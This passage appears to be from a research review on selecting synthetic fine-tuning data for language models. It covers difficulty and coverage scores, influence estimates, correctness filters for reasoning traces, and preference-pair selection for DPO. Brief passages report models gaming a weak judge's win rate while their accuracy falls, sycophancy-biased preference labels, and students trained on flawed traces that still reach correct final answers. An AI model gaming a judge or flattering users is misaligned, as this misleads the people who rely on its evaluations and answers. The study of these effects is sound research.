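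Pandia, Misra and Ettinger examined coverage more directly in *Rethinking Data Selection* (November 2026). They applied five difficulty scores to three sets of multiple-choice questions about everyday and social situations, then fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B on between 1% and 75% of each set. Four of the scores were perplexity, the model's confidence in the right answer, how much that confidence varied during training, and how much the gradients varied. The fifth compared a model that had seen the questions with one that had seen only the answers. Random selection was usually competitive with all five and often the best.

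To measure coverage, Pandia and colleagues grouped the examples into clusters by the model's hidden states. They then calculated the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the distributions of the full dataset and the selected subset across these clusters. A divergence of zero means that both have the same proportion of examples in each cluster. Random subsets always had the lowest average divergence. Across methods and subset sizes, lower divergence went with higher accuracy (rank correlations from −0.71 to −0.90).

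These correlations probably overstate the role of coverage because they combine subsets of very different sizes. A subset with 75% of the data will both resemble the full dataset more closely and produce a better model than a subset with 1%. Pandia and colleagues say they have not established that the relationship is causal.

Their second experiment is a better test. They divided the data into as many clusters as there were examples to select and took one random example from each. On the three question sets, this did about as well as random selection, which makes sense if random selection already covers the data. They then tried it on 50,000 examples from the more varied TÜLU 3 mixture, training OLMo 2 7B.

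| Selection (share of the 50,000) | MMLU | BBH | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| random, 5% | 61.2 | 48.8 | 36.5 |
| coverage, 5% | 62.6 | 48.8 | 31.8 |
| random, 25% | 61.7 | 48.2 | 37.5 |
| coverage, 25% | 62.6 | 48.4 | 40.2 |
| all the data | 62.2 | 48.5 | 45.9 |

Across three benchmarks and five subset sizes, selecting examples to cover the data beat random selection in 11 of 15 comparisons, tied in one and lost in three. Most of the margins were small. Selecting by difficulty could fail badly at the smallest size, where a model trained on the 1% of examples with the highest perplexity scored 11.5 on BBH and 6.5 on HumanEval, compared with 47.4 and 30.8 for random selection. When the selection already covered the data, picking the highest-perplexity example in each cluster did no better than picking one at random.

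### Where ratings and influence scores helped

Rated examples have done better in some recent experiments. Mehri and colleagues had GPT-4o mini describe the strengths of each LIMA example, then used the descriptions to write 10,000 new examples and improve their answers. The same model judged about half of the revised answers to be better than the first drafts. Fine-tuning on 4,000 examples that passed this check gave a length-corrected win rate of 42.6% on AlpacaEval 2, higher than with a random sample and close to the 44.0% from all 10,000. The standard error on each figure is about 1.7 points, so the filtered set may have been as good as the full one.

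The judge had an easier task here than in AlpaGasus. It compared two answers to the same question and removed the cases where revision had failed, rather than ranking unrelated examples. *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) also reports a gain from filtering. Llama-2-7B-Chat usually did better after training on examples that DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, had approved than on random ones, although random samples of intermediate size sometimes worked as well.

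*Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence* samples several answers to each instruction and selects examples based on how widely those answers differ in meaning. Across three data pools and two base models, 10,000 examples chosen this way beat other strong selection methods on six tests of reasoning, knowledge and coding. If those other methods do worse than random samples, though, beating them is only weak evidence that the method is useful.

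*OPTIMSYN* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that a score can predict training effect. The researchers gave each synthetic example a gradient-based influence score, targeting a set of validation questions. They then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on random subsets of 2,000 and 4,000 examples and compared each subset's overall influence with the fine-tuned model's accuracy. Influence explained 57% of the variation in accuracy for the smaller subsets and 54% for the larger ones. The gains in accuracy levelled off slightly among the subsets with the highest influence.

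Fan and colleagues used the influence score to reward a model that writes a rubric for each source document. A second model follows the rubric to produce a question and answer, and the reward is that example's influence on the student. In history and social science, the resulting data raised the student's MMLU-Pro score to 57.0%, compared with 52.8% for the best existing dataset they tried. The datasets differed in teacher, source and size, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the influence scores. In medicine, they calculated influence on the MedQA test questions and also reported results on MedQA, so that result is not an independent test.

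Fan and colleagues also report that synthetic examples can be close to the validation questions in embedding space and still train the student poorly, and that closeness in gradients is a better guide. Ivison and colleagues found nearly the reverse. On the small pool, LESS, which uses a similar influence estimate, scored 44.2, while RDS+ scored 46.4. The two findings are compatible if the usefulness of similarity depends on the pool. Ivison and colleagues were searching a huge mixture for relevant tasks, whereas Fan and colleagues' synthetic examples were all about the right subject, so topic could not be used to separate the good ones from the bad.

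### Honesty and refusals

Few of these evaluations measure behaviour. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard record which answer a judge prefers, and a flattering or overconfident answer might win. IFEval comes closer because it tests whether a model follows instructions, but only instructions such as keeping to a word limit.

TruthfulQA, which asks questions that invite common misconceptions, is the clearest measure of honesty. In Shen's experiment on Alpaca, the model trained on the examples that ChatGPT rated highest scored 41.4%, compared with 42.5% for random examples and 43.7% for the longest answers. Before fine-tuning, the model scored 38.8%. Selecting by rating brought no visible gain in truthfulness over random selection, though gaps of about one point from single runs are too small to rank the methods. Diddee and Ippolito used TruthfulQA only as part of an average with tests of knowledge and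 reasoning.

In medicine, Fan and colleagues tested their student model on HealthBench, where an AI judge grades answers to health questions. The student scored 74.8%, up from 70.1% before fine-tuning but well below the 87.7% of Qwen3-8B-Instruct, the developer's chat version of the same model. The chat version scored lower than the student on most of the medical knowledge tests, so the ranking again depended on the kind of test.

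Ivison and colleagues did not analyse safety, and their selection method could plausibly affect it. The TÜLU 3 pool includes about 274,000 examples from three datasets that teach a model when to refuse and how to resist attempts to get round its safeguards. These safety examples make up about 6% of the pool and 12% of the official TÜLU 3 mixture. RDS+ selected examples by their similarity to mathematics, coding, reading and chat questions, a criterion that does not favour safety examples. If it dropped most of them, none of the seven evaluations would have shown it.

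## Reasoning examples with checked answers

Correctness is the least disputable rating of a synthetic example, because people seldom disagree about whether a mathematics answer is right. It matters most for reasoning models, which write out a chain of steps, called a trace, before they answer. Developers often train a small reasoning model on a larger one's traces, and many discard every trace that ends in a wrong answer. The largest set of experiments on discarding these traces found little benefit. With one exception, the outcomes below are measures of skill.

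### Eight filters in OpenThoughts

The OpenThoughts project builds public training data for reasoning models. *Data Recipes for Reasoning Models* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) tested each step of the project's recipe in more than 1,000 controlled experiments. For each condition, the researchers normally made 31,600 examples, fine-tuned the same student, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and averaged its scores on eight benchmarks of competition mathematics, programming and science. The teacher was DeepSeek-R1 except in experiments that compared teachers.

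To test answer filters, they had the teacher write 63,200 answers, 16 per question. For each filter, they drew 31,600 examples from the answers that passed. They also trained one student on a random half of the 63,200 answers and another on all of them.

| Answers kept | Code questions | Mathematics questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| all 63,200 | 42.2 | 41.9 | 38.3 |
| random half | 39.8 | 41.6 | 36.5 |
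| judged correct by GPT-4o-mini | 40.7 | 40.0 | 35.6 |
| matching the most common of the 16 answers | 41.3 | 41.0 | 35.7 |
| highest fastText score | 42.3 | 40.7 | 36.8 |
| 8 shortest of 16 | 42.0 | 41.1 | 36.2 |
| 8 longest of 16 | 41.0 | 40.5 | 37.5 |
| judged to be in English only | 40.6 | 41.1 | 37.4 |
| judged free of paragraphs over 750 words | 30.3 | 38.0 | 35.9 |
| containing Python code | 41.7 | | |

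(For code and science, the fastText classifier had learned to tell DeepSeek-R1's answers from GPT-4o-mini's.)

No filter clearly beat training on the full set, so Guha and colleagues dropped answer filtering from their recipe. But the full set is twice as large as the filtered sets, so a random half of it is a fairer comparison. On code questions, seven of the eight filters beat the random half, by up to 2.5 points. On mathematics questions, all seven filters did worse than the random half, and on science questions three did better and four did worse. The two filters meant to select correct answers, GPT-4o-mini's verdict and the majority answer, helped a little on code and did slightly worse than the random half on the other two subjects.

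Most of these gaps are small. The standard errors, about half a point, come from repeating the tests, not from retraining the student. Guha and colleagues give two different scores for DeepSeek-R1 as a teacher of code, 42.3 in the main text and 38.0 in an appendix, a larger difference than the gain from any filter.

Neither correctness filter used an answer key. GPT-4o-mini is much weaker at competition mathematics than DeepSeek-R1, so it presumably rejected some correct solutions to hard problems and passed some incorrect ones. The experiment is therefore better evidence against using unreliable checks than against selecting correct solutions.

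### Stricter checks

An earlier dataset from the same project, OpenThoughts-114K, used better checks. Its developers compared mathematics answers with known ones, ran programs against tests, and discarded the examples that failed. Guha and colleagues later trained student models on verified and unverified versions of the data. At 7 billion parameters, the model trained on verified data averaged 41.9, below the 45.0 for unverified data. At 32 billion, verified data scored higher, at 64.5 compared with 62.1.

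Perhaps a stronger student model can already do the useful steps in a flawed solution and so learns mainly the errors. The unverified set may also have been larger, since verification removes examples, but that would not explain why it produced the worse model at 32 billion parameters. At both sizes, scores changed most on the science benchmarks, although the developers had never verified the science examples. Something other than removing wrong answers probably affected the scores, so Guha and colleagues are right to say only that verification "may" hurt the smaller model.

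Filtering also didn't help in a comparison that used equal numbers of examples. GPT-4o-mini, again a weak model, wrote a unit test for each Python answer in a pool of 45,000 examples. Students trained on 16,000 examples that passed their tests scored 36.0 on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, while students trained on 16,000 random examples scored 38.5. Students trained on the random examples also scored higher on the other two programming benchmarks.

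### Rating the question instead

The choice of questions mattered more than the choice of answers. Guha and colleagues compared 27 sources of code questions, using DeepSeek-R1 to answer all of them, and the model trained on the best source scored 17.2 points higher than the one trained on the worst. Mixing the top two sources gave a score of 41.3, while spreading the same number of examples over the top 16 gave 36.4.

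Some filters that rated individual questions also helped. One kept the questions that GPT-4o-mini graded as hardest. Another had a model answer each question briefly and kept the questions with the longest answers.

| Questions kept | Code | Mathematics | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| random | 39.7 | 35.2 | 33.8 |
| rated most difficult | 43.0 | 35.5 | 33.5 |
| longest answers from GPT-4.1-mini | 40.5 | 41.9 | 35.9 |

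Each filter worked well in at least one subject and had almost no effect in at least one other. The difficulty rating didn't improve programming. Students trained on the hardest code questions averaged 27.7 on the programming benchmarks, compared with 28.6 for random questions, and gained only on mathematics and science. The length filter's effect depended heavily on which model wrote the answers. When GPT-4o-mini wrote them for the mathematics questions, the student's average fell to 6.8.

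As with instruction data, the weaker model was the better teacher. DeepSeek-R1 outscores QwQ-32B by 9% on CodeElo (programming), 8% on GPQA Diamond (graduate science) and 23% on JEEBench (engineering entrance exams). Yet QwQ-32B's answers produced the better student for all three subjects, for instance 44.2 against 41.6 for mathematics questions. On the science benchmarks alone, though, the student trained on DeepSeek-R1's science answers did slightly better, 49.0 against 48.0.

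The final dataset contained 1.2 million examples, with QwQ-32B as the teacher and no answer filter. The 7-billion-parameter model trained on it averaged 55.3 on twelve benchmarks, four of which were not used to design the recipe. DeepSeek's distilled model of that size averaged 42.9. So training on unfiltered answers could produce an excellent model by the standards of mid-2025, though nobody trained a filtered version at that scale for comparison.

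### Hard questions go first

A correctness filter tends to remove hard questions, as does a single cut-off applied across all prompts. Suppose a pool has equal numbers of easy and hard questions, and the teacher solves 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones. Easy questions then account for 75% of the correct answers but only 12.5% of the wrong ones, so keeping only the correct answers makes the dataset easier as well as cleaner.

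Ahmad, Narenthiran and colleagues (2025) observed this effect in *OpenCodeReasoning*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on DeepSeek-R1's solutions to competition programming problems, grouped by whether the code passed its tests.

| Training solutions | Number | LiveCodeBench | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|
| all | 445,618 | 54.1 | 16.59 |
| passed the tests | 151,251 | 47.0 | 15.34 |
| failed the tests | 151,251 | 52.3 | 15.53 |

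A model trained on programs that didn't work scored more than five points higher on LiveCodeBench than one trained on programs that did. Ahmad and colleagues found that the failed solutions came from harder problems. In this dataset, the benefit of hard problems outweighed the harm from wrong solutions, so the result doesn't mean that errors themselves help a model. Separating the two effects would require comparing a passing and a failing solution to each problem.

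Filtering for correct answers can also remove long traces, because teachers write more on hard problems. In *Hint Tuning* (2026), a student trained on all 1,000 collected traces did better than one trained on only the 421 that ended in a correct answer. Trace length varied more in the full set, with a standard deviation of about 36,300 tokens, compared with 8,300 in the filtered set. The full set was also more than twice as large, which could account for some of its advantage.

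Guha and colleagues removed reasoning traces above a maximum length from a set of 12,000 training examples. Training on the full set gave an average score of 51.4 on four benchmarks. A limit of 8,192 tokens lowered the score to 42.3, and a limit of 2,048 lowered it to 34.2. The limits also reduced the number of examples, so the drop may not be due to trace length alone.

### Learning from wrong answers

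Holding the source of the questions roughly constant shows more clearly what the errors themselves do. Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*, had Gemma-2-27B-IT write 64 solutions to each problem, then built one training set from solutions with correct final answers and another from solutions with wrong ones. Where people had written solutions, those formed a third set. The results for the smallest Gemma student, with 2 billion parameters, were:

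| Test | Human-written solutions (%) | Wrong final answers (%) | Correct final answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 29 | 40 | 38 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 17 | 19 | 23 |
| MBPP (short Python programs) | 22 | 26 | 29 |
| Countdown (reach a target number) | | 16 | 36 |

Chandra and colleagues emphasise that models trained on the wrong solutions beat those trained on human ones on all three tests that had human solutions. The last two columns matter more for deciding whether to filter a teacher's output, and there training on correct answers gave higher scores on three tests out of four. On GSM8K, training on wrong answers scored two points higher, with only 594 examples per set. The teacher had failed on few of those problems, so the wrong set probably contained harder ones. On Countdown, where one bad step ruins the solution, training on correct answers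 scored 20 points higher. All these figures are the best test score reached at any point in training, which inflates the results for every condition.

Style partly explains why the wrong solutions beat the human ones. When the 27-billion-parameter Gemma reworded the human solutions to MATH problems, without adding steps, the small student's score rose from 17% to 20%. A 9-billion-parameter student's score rose from 30% to 37%, above the 34% it reached with the teacher's own correct answers.

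Wrong solutions also contain a good deal of correct reasoning. Chandra and colleagues read ten wrong solutions from the Gemma teacher and judged that six had only minor problems, such as a slip in arithmetic. They then asked the same teacher for thoroughly flawed solutions, with invented formulas and false lemmas, and mixed these with the correct ones. The student's MATH score was 23% with no flawed solutions and fell to 18%, 14%, 12% and 8% as their share rose to 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%. Before any fine-tuning, the student had scored 12%. So wrong answers do little harm in training only when most of the reasoning behind them is sound, and checking the final answer doesn't separate these solutions from thoroughly flawed ones.

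The position of an error may also matter. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) examined 601 traces that ended in wrong answers and found that early errors typically carried through to the end. According to its title, later reinforcement learning can undo the effects of fine-tuning on corrupted reasoning. If so, developers who plan to use reinforcement learning have less reason to filter the examples beforehand.

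### Right answers from bad reasoning

Conversely, a solution can reach the correct answer through flawed reasoning. Of ten solutions with correct answers from the Gemma teacher, Chandra and colleagues judged four to be fundamentally flawed. One problem was to count the ways a student can choose four of six courses, including English and at least one of algebra and geometry. Three programmes include both mathematics courses, three include algebra but not geometry, and three include geometry but not algebra, which makes nine. The teacher counted the three programmes with both courses three times each, omitted the other six, and also got nine. This solution passes a check against the answer key, and the student model then learns to imitate the mistake.

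Tests of the student can also miss faulty reasoning, because they usually check only final answers. *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025) describes small students trained on question-answering examples in which the final answer was always correct but the trace was either right or deliberately wrong. On one dataset, the students trained on wrong traces gave the most accurate final answers. On two others, accuracy was about the same. The students' own traces were less accurate after training on wrong ones, and on one of the datasets they were poor. A benchmark of final answers would not have revealed this drop in trace accuracy, which matters to anyone who relies on reading a model's reasoning.

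### Where selection did help

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *AceMath* that adding bad synthetic data harms a model's performance. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 1.6 million mathematics examples and averaged its scores on seven benchmarks.

| Training data | Average (%) |
|---|---|
| the chosen mix (1.6 million) | 64.19 |
| the mix plus 500,000 low-quality synthetic examples | 62.95 |
| the mix without synthetic examples | 62.53 |
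| all the standard examples (2.3 million) | 63.59 |
| only examples with cross-checked answers (800,000) | 63.55 |

The extra half-million examples lowered the student's score by 1.24 points, three quarters of the drop from using no synthetic data. However, "low-quality" here describes the questions. Some were very long, and others added constraints to an existing problem, which can make it unsolvable. The teacher's trace for an unsolvable problem can't reach a valid solution, so it resembles the flawed solutions above more than an ordinary slip.

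Filtering by answer worked less well. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini solve each problem twice and kept the examples where both of its answers matched the main teacher's. Training on these alone was no better than training on everything, perhaps because the check also removed any problem too hard for GPT-4o-mini. Mixing the checked examples with a wider range of unchecked ones gave the best result.

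Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) made a similar choice in *Beyond Length Scaling* when they trained a generative reward model, which writes an evaluation of two answers before naming the better one. Developers commonly discard training evaluations whose verdict disagrees with the human label. Zhang and colleagues kept them all and report, without giving figures, that this worked better than aggressive filtering. The human labels may be wrong on close calls, which would make disagreement a poor sign of a bad evaluation.

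Filtering for correct answers worked most clearly in the one experiment that measured something other than skill. *Reasoning Towards Fairness* (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on reasoning traces for reading-comprehension questions and tested it for social bias. Training on traces with correct answers gave the best results in every category of bias, training on all the traces came second, and training on traces with wrong answers did significantly worse. The questions had nothing to do with fairness, so the model must have learned some general habit, perhaps sticking to what a passage says. A wrong answer in reading comprehension often means the trace departed from the passage, whereas one in competition mathematics may follow pages of good work.

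## Preference pairs that help one model and harm another

Developers can rate each of the two answers in a preference pair or the gap between them, and they often keep the pairs with the widest gap. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that a wide gap is an unreliable sign of a useful pair, but the results differ on whether usefulness depends more on the model being trained or on the quality of the chosen answer. Most of these experiments measure skill or an AI judge's preferences, though a few results cover truthfulness and harmlessness.

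### Two kinds of gap

The DPO loss for a pair is −log σ(m), where m is the pair's implicit reward margin. The margin equals β(Δc − Δr), where Δc and Δr are the changes in the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers from the reference model to the student. Before training, the student and the reference are identical, so m is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training raises the chosen answer's log-probability by 5 and lowers the rejected answer's by 15, the margin is 2 and the loss is 0.13. The margin would be the same if training lowered the chosen answer's log-probability by 10 and the rejected answer's by 30. The size of the update from a pair is proportional to 1 − σ(m), so a pair that the student already separates widely has little effect on the student.

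The explicit margin is the difference between the scores that an outside rater gives the chosen and rejected answers. UltraFeedback, the dataset used in most of these experiments, has about 64,000 prompts, each with four answers written by language models. GPT-4 scored the answers for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. In the version that most researchers use, the chosen answer is the one with the highest score, and the rejected answer is picked at random from the other three. Other developers compute the margin with a reward model.

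There are good reasons to prefer a wide explicit margin. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an answer that scores 0.2 higher than another wins only 55% of comparisons, so many narrow pairs will have the wrong label. An answer that scores 3 higher wins 95%. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) split UltraFeedback into three groups by GPT-4's score gap and trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each. The win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell as the gaps narrowed. However, pairs with wide gaps may also have better chosen answers, and this comparison doesn't separate the two effects. The narrow pairs were still useful when Pang and colleagues trained the model to imitate only the chosen answers.

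Some developers instead look for a small implicit margin, which indicates that the student has not yet learned the preference. *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) shows that the two rules can conflict. In one example, a reward model's explicit margin favored the wrong answer by 6.2 points, while the student's implicit margin favored the right one by 5.5. Huang and colleagues therefore score a pair by the size of its explicit margin minus the size of its implicit margin. This pair scores 0.7, below the dataset's average of about 1.3, so the method would probably leave it out.

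### Pairs sorted by influence

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, measured how preference pairs affect a particular student model. They drew 5,000 training pairs, 3,000 validation pairs and 300 test pairs from UltraFeedback, and used two small students, Qwen3-0.6B-Base and Llama-3.2-1B. After supervised fine-tuning, each student trained on the 5,000 pairs with DPO for five epochs (passes through the data). After each epoch, the researchers estimated every training pair's influence on the validation loss. They used an influence function that leaves out the curvature matrix, so a pair scores highly if its gradient points in the same direction as the average validation gradient.

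They then sorted the pairs into thirds by influence and continued training from the same checkpoint on each third separately. Both students showed the same pattern on the test pairs:

| Training pairs | Test loss | Average test margin |
|---|---|---|
| lowest influence | rose | fell below zero |
| middle influence | fell steadily | rose |
| highest influence | fell, then rose | kept rising |

Students trained on the lowest third came to favour the rejected answers. The result for the highest third is odd, because a larger margin normally means a lower loss. Zhang and colleagues attribute it to overfitting. For example, two test pairs that each have a margin of 1 have an average loss of 0.31. If training makes the student very confident about one pair and wrong about the other, with margins of 5 and −1, the average margin doubles to 2, but the average loss also rises to 0.66.

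Zhang and colleagues concluded that the middle third was the most valuable. Their truncated influence function keeps only the pairs whose influence falls between a lower and an upper cut-off.

The evidence against the highest third is weaker than that against the lowest. The students had already trained on all 5,000 pairs before each split, so they may have overfit sooner than they would have on fresh pairs. Zhang and colleagues also argue that errors in the validation labels make extreme scores unreliable. Such errors would bring the highest third closer to the average, but they don't explain why it does worse than the middle third.

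### A cheaper score and its win rates

Computing influence for 5,000 pairs took about ten hours on one GPU with the 1-billion-parameter student. Zhang and colleagues replaced influence with two scores that together took five minutes to compute. The first, LossDiff, is the pair's DPO loss under the student minus its loss under a copy of the student trained on the validation pairs. A high value means that training on the validation pairs also lowered the loss on this pair. The second is the implicit reward margin, or IRM. Their method, LossDiff-IRM, keeps a pair only if it falls in the middle range on both scores.

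At full scale, the method removes much less than a third of the pairs from each end. For the two largest students, keeping pairs in the middle range on one score retained 80% of them, and requiring the middle range on both scores retained 64%. Because the experiment removes both extremes together, it can't separate the benefit of removing high-scoring pairs from that of removing low-scoring ones.

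Zhang and colleagues trained five student models on selections from 48,908 UltraFeedback pairs, using DPO and a related method called SLiC. They also selected the same number of pairs in three other ways: at random, by the gap between GPT-4's scores, and by the gap between scores from a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model. The table gives the DPO win rates on AlpacaEval.

| Student | All pairs | Random | GPT-4 gap | Reward-model gap | LossDiff-IRM |
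|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.4 | 75.9 | 81.1 | 83.8 | 87.1 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 63.9 | 64.1 | 63.8 | 69.4 | 71.5 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 67.1 | 64.0 | 67.1 | 70.9 | 76.0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 66.2 | 68.2 | 71.0 | 70.8 | 76.4 |
| Pythia-410M | 73.5 | 76.6 | 79.8 | 80.6 | 85.2 |

LossDiff-IRM raised the win rate by an average of 13.58% relative to full-data training, or about 9 percentage points, across all students, both training methods and four benchmarks. It used roughly half to two thirds of the data.

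Selecting by the reward model's gap beat full-data training in 39 of the 40 comparisons, and in the table it achieved more than half of LossDiff-IRM's average gain. The reward model was small, so a better one might have narrowed the difference. LossDiff-IRM also benefited from cut-offs tuned for each student, and the published tuning curves use the same benchmarks as the final results. Among more elaborate methods, Huang and colleagues' score slightly beat LossDiff-IRM for Qwen3-8B-Base on the UltraFeedback test. RS-DPO, which builds new pairs from the student's own answers, beat it for the same student on AlpacaEval, 74.1 to 71.5.

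The win rate compares each student with its version from before preference training and counts a tie as half a win. A 50% win rate therefore means no improvement, and rates for different students aren't comparable. The judge was Qwen3-32B for the two 8-billion-parameter students and GLM-4-Plus for the three Pythia models. The judging instructions listed the same qualities as those for MT-Bench. Zhang and colleagues call the win rate length-controlled, but the only control they describe is an instruction to ignore length, as in Shen's check. They did not test refusals or sycophancy.

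A model can win more comparisons while getting worse in other ways. In *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), Oh, Lee and colleagues trained small models with online DPO, in which the model keeps writing new answers and a judge labels them. In the harmlessness setting with a weak judge, some models won more than 90% of comparisons while their accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by over ten points.

Oh and colleagues also tested a rule that chose prompts on which the student was uncertain and pairs with a wide implicit margin. The rule did not consistently improve win rate over random pairs, even though each round of selecting pairs and updating the model took about 20 times as long. It did help Gemma-2B avoid occasional collapses. With one judge, random selection lowered that model's benchmark accuracy by an average of 9.6 points, with very large differences between runs. The selection rule left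 its accuracy almost unchanged.

### Does a pair's value depend on the student?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that a preference pair can help one model and harm another. Among other evidence, they cite that LossDiff-IRM chose different pairs for different students, with more overlap within the Pythia family than between families. They also point out that selecting pairs by GPT-4's gap helped most students but not Qwen3-8B-Base, whose win rate on Vicuna-Bench fell from 62.1% with all the pairs to 52.2% with GPT-4's selection. However, Vicuna-Bench has only 80 questions, so a ten-point difference could be partly chance. On AlpacaEval, the two results were almost identical.

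None of this directly shows that the same pair had opposite effects. Two students could get different selections because the scores are noisy, or because a pair was very useful to one and slightly useful to the other. A better test would train each student on the pairs selected for the other and check whether it did worse than when trained on its own pairs. Zhang and colleagues don't report such a test.

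Other evidence suggests that students have much in common. *Less is More* (2025), a study of preference selection, found that implicit margins from different models were highly correlated, while implicit and explicit margins were almost unrelated. In Zhang and colleagues' own experiment, the reward model rated every pair without any information about the student, yet the pairs selected using its ratings helped all five students.

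The validation set may also matter less than the theory suggests. When Zhang and colleagues reversed 40% of the validation labels, LossDiff-IRM still gave Llama-3.1-8B a win rate of 80.4% on AlpacaEval, compared with 87.1% with clean labels and 78.4% when the model was trained on all the pairs. Some of the benefit may therefore come from removing unusual pairs, regardless of which responses the validation labels favor.

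### The chosen answer or the gap

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, argue that the quality of the chosen answer matters most. Their theory starts from the distributions of chosen answers, π_w, and rejected answers, π_l. If the two are drawn independently, the policy that minimises the DPO loss is

π_DPO(y|x) ∝ [π_w(y|x) / π_l(y|x)]^(1/β) · π_ref(y|x)

Preference training makes a model more likely to give answers that are more common among the chosen answers than among the rejected ones. If the chosen and rejected answers have the same distribution, the model learns nothing. Once the distributions differ, making the rejected answers worse may have little effect, because it may affect only answers that are already rare among the chosen ones.

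To test this, Pan and colleagues collected answers from several models and had a 27-billion-parameter reward model rate them. For each prompt they picked five answers, from best to worst, and built training sets with different combinations. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model that had been through supervised fine-tuning but not preference training, and averaged three runs. The UltraFeedback results were:

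| Chosen / rejected answer | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| before DPO | 12.7 | 46.8 | 76.8 |
| low / worst | 25.8 | 56.1 | 79.3 |
| medium / worst | 26.7 | 58.0 | 78.6 |
| high / worst | 30.9 | 61.3 | 79.5 |
| best / worst | 36.5 | 62.2 | 80.4 |
| best / low | 34.5 | 58.6 | 80.8 |
| best / medium | 34.2 | 59.4 | 80.2 |
| best / high | 33.6 | 58.7 | 79.0 |

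Improving the chosen answer from low-rated to best-rated raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by 10.7 points when the rejected answer was always the worst. Changing the rejected answer from high-rated to worst-rated raised the score by only 2.9 points when the chosen answer was always the best. The ratings predicted the training effect well in this experiment, perhaps because the answers came from different models and varied more than answers from one teacher would.

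Improving the chosen answer also widens the reward gap between it and the rejected answer, so Pan and colleagues tried to vary the two separately. When the average gap was about 3.5 reward points, better chosen answers raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 24.3 to 33.0. When they kept the chosen answers identical and replaced the rejected ones to widen the gap, the score rose by only 0.8 to 1.4 points.

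The pattern is weaker for truthfulness. On TruthfulQA, replacing a high-quality rejected answer with the worst one added 3.5 points, compared with 6.1 points from improving the chosen answer. Good chosen answers also did not improve every skill. On Open Assistant 2, a smaller dataset, pairing the best answers with the worst lowered the score for following checkable instructions from 74.3 to 72.3.

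Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, show that preference training can work even when the chosen answers are quite weak. They took chosen answers from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and rejected answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter one, without having a model rate them. They then used these pairs to train the same starting model as the official Tülu 3. The trained model matched the official one on 11 benchmarks, although the official model's developers had used much larger models to write answers and GPT-4o to score them.

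In another experiment, Geng and colleagues removed the answers of stronger models from UltraFeedback and trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the remaining pairs. Imitating the chosen answers lowered its average score from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the same pairs raised it to 64.5. They conclude that the chosen answer only has to be about as good as the model's own, and that beyond this point the quality gap between the chosen and rejected answers matters most.

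A student trained on preference pairs can go beyond both answers because it learns the direction of the difference between them. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct normally wrote about 6 bold section headings per answer. When Geng and colleagues trained it to imitate answers with 3 headings, the number fell to 4.4. When they used DPO to train it to prefer 3 headings over 2, the number rose to 81. *DCRM* (2025) found more generally that models pick up differences between chosen and rejected answers roughly in proportion to how often they occur, whether or not they are relevant to quality.

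Pan and colleagues' formula allows a model to become much better than its chosen answers, although they write that this can't reasonably be expected. Suppose 50% of the reference model's answers are good, the rejected answers come from that model, and 60% of the chosen answers are good. With β = 1, the ideal student gives good answers 60% of the time. With β = 0.1, a common setting, the formula raises those 3-to-2 odds to the tenth power, and the figure becomes 98%. Real training stops well short of this ideal, but the direction agrees with Geng and colleagues and with the table above, where pairing low-rated answers with the worst ones doubled the AlpacaEval 2 score.

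Pan and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues agree that a pair needs some contrast, but that the widest gap doesn't guarantee the best pair. Both also give the student a role. Pan and colleagues' formula includes the reference model, and their AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 34.5 to 39.4 when they included 10% of data with the student's own answers. The two groups disagree about whether a rating made without the student is enough. Pan and colleagues' ratings worked well, but they trained only one student, so they couldn't have seen a pair's value change between students.

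A rating that is good at picking the best answer can still produce poor preference pairs. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (2026) compared ways of combining the same scores into a ranking, each of which supplied 4,000 DPO pairs. The weighting that worked best for picking a single answer on validation data produced a model that scored 0.571 on a test with 16 samples per problem, while a rule that used one score as a strict pass-or-fail check produced a model that scored 0.758. *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) warns of a similar problem in personalised writing, where choosing pairs by implicit reward can improve the training objective but make the text worse.

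### Finding mislabelled pairs

Influence functions can also identify mislabelled pairs. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025), Min, Lee and colleagues tested this on reward models, which learn from the same kind of pairs. They took 15,000 pairs that people had labelled for helpfulness and reversed some labels to favour longer answers (6.56% of the pairs) or more sycophantic ones (4.17%). They then looked for pairs that increased the reward model's loss on a validation set chosen to oppose the bias. For sycophancy, this set contained 171 pairs in which the preferred answer was helpful and objective.

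The method scored a biased pair as more suspicious than an unbiased one 80% of the time for length bias and 71% for sycophancy, where chance would give 50%. At the same rate of false alarms, it found more biased pairs than GPT-4o did. Sycophancy is harder to detect because it depends on what the user believes. The validation set had to resemble the training data. For length bias, using one from a different dataset lowered the figure from 80% to 62%.

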